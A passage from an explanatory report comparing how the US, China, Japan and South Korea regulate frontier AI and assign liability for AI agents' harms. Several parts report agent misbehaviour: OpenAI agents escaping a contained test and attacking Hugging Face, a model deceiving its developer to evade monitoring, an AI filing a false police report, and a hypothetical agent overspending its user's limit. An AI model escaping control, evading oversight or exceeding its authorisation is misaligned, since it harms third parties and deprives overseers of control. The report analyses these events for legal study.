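California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These laws are the closest American equivalent to the EU's rules on models with systemic risk. They mostly require companies to disclose how they manage risks, and don't require models to be licensed or victims to be compensated.

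California's SB 53 came first, and most of it took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and review it every year, according to the law firm O'Melveny. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish a less detailed report when they release a model.

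Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that developers must report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Those employees can sue if a company violates their rights, but only the attorney general can enforce the other duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

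Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits are its most significant addition, because under a disclosure law without them, the public depends on a company's description of itself.

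The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin, while the EU can fine a model developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

They also limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. As enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it did not meet that test, although hundreds of agents had escaped their developer's control. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

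### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies that oppose state AI laws want a single national rule, and some federal policymakers have tried to remove the state laws before agreeing on a national rule. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1.

The Federal Communications Commission suggested in September 2025 that it might use its existing powers to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered too burdensome.

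An executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a state law by itself. Illinois enacted its law seven months after the order, and New York went on to open registration for developers under the RAISE Act. For developers deciding what to prepare for, only the state laws set dates.

A court could still block state AI laws, which the Senate refused to do. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the state is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The requirement is modest, and Sokhansanj, a commentator for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have complied. But a broad ruling from an appeal court could endanger other transparency laws,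 including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which work mainly by making companies publish information.

The federal government keeps a role in enforcement. An executive order of June 2026 addresses criminal use of agents. A president cannot create crimes by order, so prosecutors must rely on offences Congress has already enacted, and victims gain no new right to damages. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

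### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face. The case directly tests the American approach, because the state is using two old, general laws against an agent's developer. No customer was instructing the agent and no one else had deployed it, so OpenAI has fewer parties to share the blame with than most developers would.

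California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively but left out safeguards while testing them, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. If Bonta can prove that there were warning signs, OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, an argument that AB 316 still allows developers to make.

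Bonta's claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rests partly on his allegation that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight of its tests but did not provide them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he also alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. This part of the case could succeed even if a court never decided who was legally responsible for the agents' acts, because OpenAI itself would have deceived the public.

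The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Judges developed it for problems like blocked roads and polluted water, and states have since used it against entire industries, with mixed results. California courts held former lead paint makers liable, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. Bonta has to persuade a court that testing dangerous agents without adequate controls threatens the public, not just the one company the agents attacked.

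OpenAI disputes the premise of the lawsuit. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state appears to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. These steps may count in its favour when a judge decides what order is necessary, but other companies' similar problems could also be evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

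The state is asking for court orders that would end the alleged practices, make the two defendants give up any profits from them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. Courts can count violations differently when a company has misled many people. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted individual misleading communications and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million.

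None of those penalties would go to Hugging Face. The company could sue for damages itself, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in the summer that it would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). Courts may therefore rule on OpenAI's obligations to the public before any court decides what a developer owes the direct victim of its agents.

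Four nonprofits extend the argument to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, suing them under the same statute in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Among other examples, they allege that an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

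## China: defined limits on what an agent may decide

China has a national policy document devoted to AI agents, whereas the EU's AI Act covers them without naming them. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published the Implementation Opinions on AI agents jointly with the state planning commission and the industry ministry. The document both promotes and restrains agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the document lists 19 typical uses, in fields from scientific research to social governance.

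The Implementation Opinions define agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't execute anything.

### Three classes of decision

The central provision, item 6, sorts decisions into three classes by how much say the user has. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates them as decisions "reserved exclusively for users", those "requiring user authorization" and "autonomous agent decisions". The text calls for clear boundaries between the classes but does not specify where they lie or who should draw them. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or approve loans, but item 6 does not assign these actions to any class.

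One developer could let its shopping agent compare prices freely, require it to ask before each purchase, and let only the customer change the spending limit. Another could let its agent buy anything under $200 without asking. Both designs seem compatible with the text.

Users keep the right to know what the agent does, and they have the final say even over decisions the agent may make alone. It is unclear what a final say means for those decisions, but the most workable reading is that users set limits in advance and can stop the agent at any time. If users had to approve every decision beforehand, the agent would decide nothing alone, and a right only to reverse decisions afterwards would help little if a seller refused returns.

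Agents must also stay within their user's authorisation. The order for forty batteries exceeded the customer's $200 limit, so it was plainly unauthorised, but the Implementation Opinions do not specify whether such an order is valid or who pays for it. Under the E-Commerce Law of 2018, a contract concluded by an automated system binds whoever uses the system. The law has no special rule for software that does not follow its instructions.

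### Sensitive sectors, low-risk uses and a registry

Item 11 divides agents by area of use. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", regulators decide which uses to permit and can require filing (registering a service with the authorities), testing and recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the ministries rely on companies to assess themselves and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to set rules.

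The text does not list the sensitive sectors. It supports compulsory technical standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment of finance, government services and the courts. It is unclear whether a shopping agent would fall in a sensitive sector. The Implementation Opinions encourage agents for online shopping and paying bills, but an agent that pays bills handles people's money, so it might count as finance. In the EU, a developer can check the list of high-risk uses and see that shopping is not on it.

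The ministries also plan to explore a registration platform that would give agents digital identities. People and other programs could look up an agent's declared capabilities, developer and compliance certificates. A seller who received an odd order could then check which company was behind the agent, and a court would have a name to start from. This would partly solve the problem that *How to Count AIs* raises, of telling one agent from another. But the plan has no launch date and doesn't require registration, and a voluntary registry would probably miss the agents whose owners most want to stay anonymous.

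### Guidance without penalties

The Implementation Opinions are policy guidance, not law. They contain no fines and give injured people no right to sue. Under Chinese law, only statutes, regulations and formal government rules can create administrative penalties, so the ministries could not have included fines in policy guidance. If an agent exceeds its user's authorisation, the authorities can punish the developer only under a separate law.

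In China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Wang Xinrui of the law firm Shihui Partners says he thinks the guidance is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the largest platforms. These organisations still have good reason to follow it, because the three ministries that issued it also write standards and enforce binding rules. They had also just seen the authorities block the foreign purchase of Manus, an agent developer.

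Companies have responded with voluntary pacts. In July, Baidu and other internet firms signed one on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi launched a broader convention. Its eight measures include shared infrastructure to connect agents and ways to verify them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). A research institute under the industry ministry led the effort, so this self-regulation is not very independent of the state. A pact among companies also does not compensate a customer whose agent has overspent.

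Parts of the guidance could become binding through technical standards. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report in which a major standards body identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards.

### The binding rules on AI services

Most agents run on generative AI, which China has regulated since 2023. Reed Smith advises that a company supplying an agent to customers or other outsiders will probably have to file both its algorithm and its generative AI service with the regulators. Companies that use an agent only internally do not need to file. In practice, only Chinese companies and foreign ones with a local presence can file, so a developer cannot avoid the requirement by serving the Chinese public from a country with weaker rules.

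Fines are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), far below California's maximum. The authorities' power to revoke a company's business licence or order its service to shut down is a stronger threat. Companies must also report security incidents within four hours.

Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that the older rules focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection and gave little guidance on autonomous agents. A filing system designed around what a model writes is a poor way to check whether an agent stays within a spending limit.

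Newer measures on human-like AI have applied to companies since 15 July 2026. According to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), they cover services that imitate human traits to sustain an emotional relationship with the user, and exclude customer service bots and workplace assistants. AI Safety in China adds that they ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. The measures would not cover an ordinary shopping agent, but they might cover one that acted as a customer's friend.

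In response to the deadline, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off custom agents in Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most popular AI apps, by 15 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories.

### When an AI makes a promise

The Hangzhou case, in which an app promised a user 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong, shows how a Chinese court decides whether an AI's words bind the company behind it. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect, although some accounts date the ruling to January 2026. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain the court's reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

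Chinese law recognises natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations as civil subjects, meaning those who can hold rights and make binding commitments. AI is none of these, so the court held that the app could not commit itself to anything. The app also could not serve as the company's agent, representative or messenger.

The judges then found no evidence that the company had used the app to convey a promise it had already decided to make. They also held that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise because the output of generative AI is so uncertain.

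Those last two points limit the ruling. If a shop sets up its sales agent to offer refunds of up to 500 yuan, the agent is communicating a decision the shop has already made, and customers have good reason to believe the offer. A court could hold the shop to that offer without treating the agent as a person. The Hangzhou ruling therefore gives little protection to a business that regrets a deal its agent made.

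The company won on negligence because it showed that it had taken precautions and the user had suffered no actual loss. It had put warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. It had also completed the state's filings and security assessments for its model, and it used several layers of safeguards. Developers can therefore also use their filings as evidence of care if somebody sues. The court said it would expect more of services in areas such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

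Chinese courts sometimes rule against AI providers. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article on the thinking behind the top court's rules, mentions a case in which a provider was liable after its AI invented a criminal accusation. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements, according to Jiang's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (2026). Liang describes rulings against platforms that let users train models on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and generate lookalikes.

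### Fault for software, strict liability for machines

Besides fault and strict liability, China's Civil Code has a third standard, presumed fault, under which the defendant must prove that it was not at fault. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that presumed fault and strict liability apply only where a statute provides for them.

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, made ordinary fault the default for harm involving AI in its guidance on AI disputes (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Zhao points out that the guidance is a judicial policy document and creates no new law, but it has considerable authority in practice because it tells courts nationwide how to apply existing laws. The court wanted to avoid burdening a young industry with too much liability. Its president, Zhang Jun, had told China's legislature in March that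 judges were allowing a "margin for error" in innovation, as Dang reported in the South China Morning Post.

The main exception is for defective products, for which the Civil Code makes producers strictly liable. In Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), the law professor Sun Haoliang explains that self-driving cars and other physical AI products come under this rule. Generative AI generally comes under the fault rule because it mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone. Using it in medicine or finance raises the provider's duty of care but does not make the provider strictly liable.

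Sun's reasoning suits a chatbot that gives a wrong answer better than an agent that spends money or deletes files. Even if a warehouse robot and a purchasing agent ran on the same model, a worker injured by a defect in the robot would not have to prove carelessness, but a customer whose savings the agent had spent probably would. The EU's Product Liability Directive treats both the robot and the software as products, but it would not cover the lost savings.

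When judges assess fault, they must consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, where it operates and how much harm it could do. They also consider what precautions the developer took, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the damage. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, according to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. In California, by contrast, an agent's unpredictability may help its developer.

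The guidance also makes fault easier to prove. Sun explains that if a company refuses without good reason to produce electronic records it controls, the court may presume that the other side's claim about them is true. As in the EU, a developer would therefore take a risk by withholding its agent's logs.

### Growth, control and the question of who pays

Chinese officials say that controlling agents will help the industry grow. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) acknowledges that agents can leak private data, act without permission and get out of control, and it describes development and security as reinforcing each other. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University makes a similar case for the top court's guidance, comparing rules to a seat belt.

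The argument is plausible for everyday products, since few people would give an agent access to their bank account if they couldn't limit what it spent. It is weaker where a precaution makes the product less attractive. For example, an agent that asks before every purchase is safer but more tiresome to use. The Implementation Opinions call safety a baseline requirement, but the government's measurable target is for adoption, with more than 70 percent uptake of agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

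Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears about runaway agents overstated, because people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. Two months after the Implementation Opinions appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. Hard limits are a reasonable answer only if agents can't get around them. Chinese policymakers have since paid more attention to the problem, and a new national AI safety framework in September covered risks from agents, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

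A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to divide liability when an agent causes harm. Reed Smith notes that responsibility may be spread among the agent's developer, the company that supplied the underlying model, the business that deployed the agent and the employee who used it. The firm sees no clear answer in current Chinese law and advises companies to divide responsibility in their contracts. The Implementation Opinions similarly encourage platforms to write fair user agreements that define each side's rights and responsibilities.

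But the platform drafts the agreement, and the customer can usually only accept it. The Civil Code voids terms that exclude liability for personal injury, so no user agreement could take away the customer's claim for burned hands, but a claim for the $6,000 is less secure. A contract between the customer and the platform also cannot settle what either owes to a seller who never signed it.

The top court has gone further for cars. Shen explains that when a driver and a driver-assistance system are both to blame for an accident, each side pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are impossible to determine. For other AI, the court leaves a lot to individual judges. It tells them to divide responsibility reasonably among developers, providers and users, taking into account whether a model is general or specialised and open or closed.

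China has no national AI law, though one could set firmer rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on AI legislation in its plan for 2026, and scholars have published three model laws, the latest from a group based at Nanjing University. In November, officials said planned legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which gives no timetable.

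## Japan and South Korea: two promotional laws with different duties

Japan and South Korea have each passed a law to encourage their companies to use more AI. South Korea's parliament approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and Japan's approved the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Korean Act also requires companies to tell users about their use of AI, supervise systems that could seriously harm people, and manage the risks of the largest models. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules, whereas the Japanese Act has no fines. Neither law mentions AI agents by name.

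Timing may explain part of the difference. The Korean Act followed an agreement between the ruling and opposition parties, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). It came a few months after the EU adopted its AI Act. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Japan's government also preferred strong regulation in early 2024. But by the time the Japanese bill reached parliament in February 2025, the new US administration had revoked the previous president's order on AI, and the EU no longer looked like the obvious model.

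The two countries also had different starting points. One Asia Lawyers' newsletter on Japan's AI law, *日本の AI 法制* (2026), explains that Japan had relied entirely on voluntary guidelines. Japanese officials wanted a legal basis for those guidelines and for their own inquiries into AI, and a short law was enough to provide it.

### A Japanese law without fines

Most of the 28 articles in Japan's Act deal with the government's tasks. Article 7 of the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), covers businesses that develop, supply or use AI. They must cooperate with national and local government measures, and they should "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI. The Act does not require developers to test an agent before releasing it.

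The government's main tool is Article 16, under which officials are to study cases where improper uses of AI have infringed people's rights, then give guidance and advice to the businesses concerned. One Asia Lawyers note that the wording obliges the government to do this. Press reports suggest that officials are also considering naming companies in some cases. Being named could hurt a famous company more than a modest fine would, but it would have little effect on a developer with no reputation to lose in Japan.

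METI, the economy ministry, describes Japan's policy as combining existing laws with voluntary standards. The government would add new legal rules only for risks that it can't expect businesses to deal with voluntarily. *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), which METI wrote with the communications ministry, MIC, gives further reasons for this approach: legislation lags behind the technology, detailed obligations might inhibit innovation, and AI could help a country whose workforce is shrinking. In its first AI plan, from December 2025, the government aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

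This argument works best where an existing law covers the harm, as fraud law does when someone uses an agent to commit fraud. It works less well for precautions that no existing law requires, such as containing a powerful model during tests.

The main criticism of the Act is that it is too weak, and members of parliament seem to have shared some of that concern. Committees in both houses attached resolutions asking the government to consider binding, risk-based rules if existing laws and guidelines cannot handle new dangers. They also warned officials not to demand too much information from businesses.

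One Asia Lawyers expect the law to keep changing. On 14 July 2026 the cabinet approved a second AI plan, partly in response to the rapid progress of agents. In it, the government promises to review the Act continually, use Article 16 more quickly and keep studying who should be liable when AI causes harm.

### What Japan's guidelines expect of agents

Two sets of non-binding guidelines contain the details. The government's AI headquarters, led by the prime minister, adopted the first set in December 2025. That set recommends that businesses involve senior management in overseeing AI, tell users about a system's limits, guard against criminal misuse and plan for breakdowns.

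The second, the business guidelines, dates from 2024, and the ministries revised it in March 2026 to cover agents. The guidelines define an AI agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". According to a footnote, even a limited degree of autonomy is enough.

MIC and METI want businesses to keep AI within their control and let people step in when necessary. They also want businesses to keep logs, choosing what to record and how long to keep it to help find the cause of an accident and prove who was responsible. For a purchasing agent, that would mean a record of what the customer asked for, which pages the agent read and why it placed the order.

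Under the guidelines, businesses should also settle in their contracts who is responsible for what. As in China, such contracts do not help someone outside the contract whom the agent harms. The guidelines are not addressed to people who use AI outside business, such as someone who runs an agent at home.

### Negligence when nobody checks the output

Because Japan's AI law imposes no fines, the country depends heavily on civil claims to discourage carelessness. METI expects the existing liability rules to play a key role. It published guidance on those rules on 9 April 2026, after a study group of legal and technical experts had worked through hypothetical accidents. The ministry also wanted to reduce uncertainty about liability, which was making companies hesitate to develop or introduce AI.

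Japanese courts normally look for negligence in a human decision, which is hard to do when software made the decision and nobody reviewed it. METI addresses this by dividing AI into two categories, according to whether a person is supposed to make the final judgment.

The first category is assistive AI, which only helps somebody decide. A business using it must take as much care as it would without the AI, and the developer is rarely liable to third parties. The ministry cites a 2018 case in which a car navigation system sent a driver down a narrow road, where trees scratched the car. The Fukushima District Court held that the driver should have relied on their own judgment of the road, so the manufacturers did not have to pay.

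The second category is substitutive AI, which takes over all or part of a person's judgment. METI borrows its approach from cases about cash machines. If a thief has a genuine bank card and the right PIN, the machine pays out without any bank employee making a decision, so Japan's Supreme Court, in judgments from 1993 and 2003, looked at whether the bank had set up and managed the whole system carefully. METI would judge a business that uses substitutive AI in the same way. The business would have to build a sound process around the AI and keep monitoring it, but would not have to catch every mistake.

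An AI must meet two conditions to count as substitutive:

- **Necessity.** Leaving decisions to the AI must bring benefits that would be hard to get if a person made the final decision, such as handling far more work than people could.
- **Accuracy and safety.** The AI must do the job at least as well as a reasonable person would. It can meet this standard with help, for example if staff take over the difficult cases.

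These conditions stop a company from avoiding responsibility for an agent's actions simply by removing the human. If a company lets an agent buy supplies unsupervised and the agent is worse at it than a careful employee, the agent doesn't qualify as substitutive. The company should then have had someone check the orders, and it may be negligent for failing to do so.

In METI's case, an online school's agent misinformed a customer about a subsidy. The agent's quick answers at night and on holidays would help to satisfy the first condition. The second condition is harder to satisfy, because the subsidy is an important reason to buy and courts readily expect extra care from businesses that explain their products to consumers. A clear warning to customers that an AI was answering and might be wrong would help the school.

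The customer in that case has lost only money, but METI still treats the false description as a possible tort. The EU's Product Liability Directive would not cover the customer's loss.

Developers have heavier duties for substitutive agents than for assistive ones. The developer of a substitutive agent must design it to handle outside information and tools properly, and explain to the business where people should step in. Even for an assistive agent, METI thinks the developer may have to build in safeguards if the agent tends to behave unexpectedly and its business users could not easily manage the risk. Unpredictability can therefore add to a developer's duties under Japanese law, as it does in China.

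This is only the ministry's interpretation, and Japanese courts can reject it. The study group also left out accidents involving open-source AI and accidents in which the developer, supplier and business user are three separate companies. Many agents are built or supplied in one of these ways. METI admits that it is still hard to say specifically who is liable for what an agent does.

### Robots are products in Japan, but software is not

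Japan also has strict liability for defective products, but its Product Liability Act covers only movables, meaning physical things that somebody has manufactured or processed. A machine that contains software is therefore a product under the Act, but software on its own is not.

One of METI's cases involves a warehouse robot with an AI that diagnoses faults. If the AI recommends disabling a safeguard despite a warning that the battery is heating up, a court would probably find the AI less safe than an ordinary technician. The manufacturer may also have to pay if it did nothing to stop untrained staff from making dangerous changes to the settings. If another company sold the same diagnostic software as an online service, a victim would have to prove that the company was careless.

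Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has studied the EU's new directive, which takes a different approach, and its implications for the Japanese Act. For now, purely digital agents remain under Japan's fault rule.

Proving fault could be difficult. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, but the company may refuse to disclose technical secrets, and judges then weigh the damage from disclosure against the need for the evidence. If the company defies an order, the court may accept the claimant's account of what the documents contain. In medical cases, Japanese judges have sometimes presumed negligence. The Supreme Court did so in 1996 when a doctor had ignored the precautions on a drug's package insert. A business that ignored the developer's instructions for an agent would be in a similar position, though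 METI considers such presumptions exceptional. Claimants in Japan therefore depend on judges to extend existing presumptions, whereas the EU has written its presumptions into legislation.

Even proof of carelessness may not be enough to win damages. METI gives the example of a factory that should have used an inspection AI able to catch 90 percent of foreign objects but used one that catches 70 percent. If the AI misses an object and somebody is hurt, nobody can tell whether the better AI would have caught it. Some Japanese courts faced a similar problem with Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, and scaled damages to the probability that a claimant had the disease. METI doubts that this approach would fit many AI cases.

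### South Korea's three sets of duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies, including foreign ones, that develop AI or offer products or services built on it. The largest foreign companies must name a local representative. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law's rules into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader governance.

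High-impact AI means systems used in certain fields that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The Act lists ten fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear power, transport, hiring and lending, and the government can add more by decree. Companies can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT whether their system counts as high-impact.

A company that offers high-impact or generative AI must tell its users in advance that the product runs on AI. For high-impact systems, it must also manage risks, protect users, put people in charge of supervising the systems, and keep records of what it has done. It must be able to explain each system's results and main criteria as far as technically possible.

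South Korea's safety duties for large models begin at 10²⁶ calculations in training, the same figure as in California's SB 53. Under the enforcement decree, the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose wide-ranging risks. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system could be both high-performance and high-impact and have to follow both sets of rules.

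The EU's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, and most of SB 53 took effect three weeks before the Korean Act. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials presented the Korean safety duties as a world first, which is an overstatement.

### Where agents fit in the Korean Act

The Act's definition of an AI system is close to the EU's and broad enough to cover agents. As in the EU, the duties that apply to an agent depend mainly on its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants or decides on loans could be high-impact, while one that only shops would probably be subject just to the transparency rules, which apply because it runs on generative AI.

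Those rules protect "users", the people or organisations that receive the AI product or service. A customer who installs a shopping agent must be told that it is AI, though the customer surely knows this already. A shop that gets a strange order from the agent is not a user, so it has no right to be told. EU guidelines are more useful because they require agents to disclose that they are AI to the people they deal with.

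The definition also leaves a gap in deployers' duties. If an employer buys a hiring agent and uses it only on its own applicants, the employer is generally a user, so most duties stay with the supplier. The applicants are not users. Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, and other civic groups have criticised the Act for doing more for the hospitals, banks and public bodies that use AI than for the people AI affects.

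### Small fines and a long grace period

The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000 (Park, 2026). California's maximum penalty for a large frontier developer is about fifty times as high. The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users about AI. If a company neglects human oversight or the safety of a large model, the ministry can fine it only if it disobeys an order to stop or correct the problem.

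The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. An agent that spends a customer's savings would probably not fall under that exception. In the meantime the ministry runs a help desk and has published guidelines on what counts as high-impact AI and on companies' duties.

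South Korea's government says the Act is meant to promote AI while building in safeguards that earn public trust (The Daily Star, *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*). Officials call their approach "minimum regulation", but the ministry refused to suspend the Act's duties before the law took effect and promised flexible enforcement instead (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

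Some critics find the law too vague. Comments in the public consultation on the enforcement decree focused on definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact AI. A company that builds one agent for many office tasks has good reason to worry, because it may not know whether a customer will use the agent to rank applicants.

Others find the law too light. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government neutralised the Act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes the ministry as saying that the grace period has an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which the article presents as a shift from oversight to economic growth.

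The grace period addresses the first complaint sensibly by giving companies time to learn what the terms mean before they risk a fine. It also makes the second complaint more justified. While it lasts, Korean officials mostly advise companies, much as Japanese officials do under Article 16, so the two laws differ less in practice than on paper. The difference will grow if the ministry starts to enforce the Act, which could happen as early as January 2027. The rules may have changed by then, as the ministry planned to set up a task force in February 2026 to review possible revisions to the Act and its guidelines, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*.

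### Compensation in South Korea

The AI Basic Act doesn't give injured people a claim for damages. They must rely on the Civil Act, which requires anyone who unlawfully harms another person, intentionally or negligently, to pay damages. A judge might treat a company's failure to supervise a high-impact agent as evidence of negligence.

South Korea's Product Liability Act, like Japan's, covers manufactured or processed movables, so it probably doesn't cover software on its own. For products that qualify, the Act's rules favor victims. A court presumes a defect if the victim was using the product normally, the harm came from something under the manufacturer's exclusive control, and such harm does not ordinarily happen without a defect. If the manufacturer knew of the defect and did nothing, and someone died or was seriously injured, the court can award up to three times the actual loss.

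South Korea also has a statutory rule on attribution that could apply to agents. Under the Framework Act on Electronic Documents and Transactions, a declaration in an electronic document counts as the sender's own if it came from a program set up to send documents automatically. A seller could use this rule to argue that an agent's order binds its user. In Japan, JIPDEC (2026), a foundation that works on digital policy, explains that responsibility for an agent's acts must fall on a developer, supplier or user, but this does not settle which of them is responsible for an order nobody wanted. The Korean rule gives a clearer starting point, but legislators wrote it for programs that send messages automatically. A court would have to decide whether it also covers a program that chooses what to buy.

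## One accident under five legal systems

The battery accident combined a financial loss with a physical injury, and separating the two makes the five legal systems easier to compare. In the first version, the agent ignores the $200 limit and buys the forty wrong batteries for $6,000, the seller refuses to take them back, and nobody gets hurt. In the second version, the agent also controls the customer's smart charger. It sends the charger the wrong voltage setting, the battery catches fire, and a visitor burns her hands.

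Both versions are set in 2027 so that the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies. Everyone involved is in the same country. As before, a developer built the agent and a company offers it to shoppers.

### The wrong purchase

The customer's easiest way to cancel the purchase may be a consumer law that isn't about AI. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, people who buy goods online from a business can generally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, whatever the seller's returns policy. Consumer laws in China and South Korea generally allow seven days. In Japan, a seller can exclude returns if it says so clearly in its advertising, and the United States has no general right to return goods bought online.

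A European who finds forty batteries on the doorstep can therefore send them back for little more than the postage. An American may have to argue that the mistake was so serious that a court shouldn't enforce the order. But the European right to cancel has exceptions, such as hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so an agent that books the wrong week can still cost its user the full price.

A customer who can't return the goods has to ask whether the law treats the AI agent's order as their own. It probably does in the United States and China, and in South Korea the seller can rely on the statute on electronic documents. In the EU, the answer depends on each country's contract law. Japan has no established theory on the question, according to Kitahama Partners.

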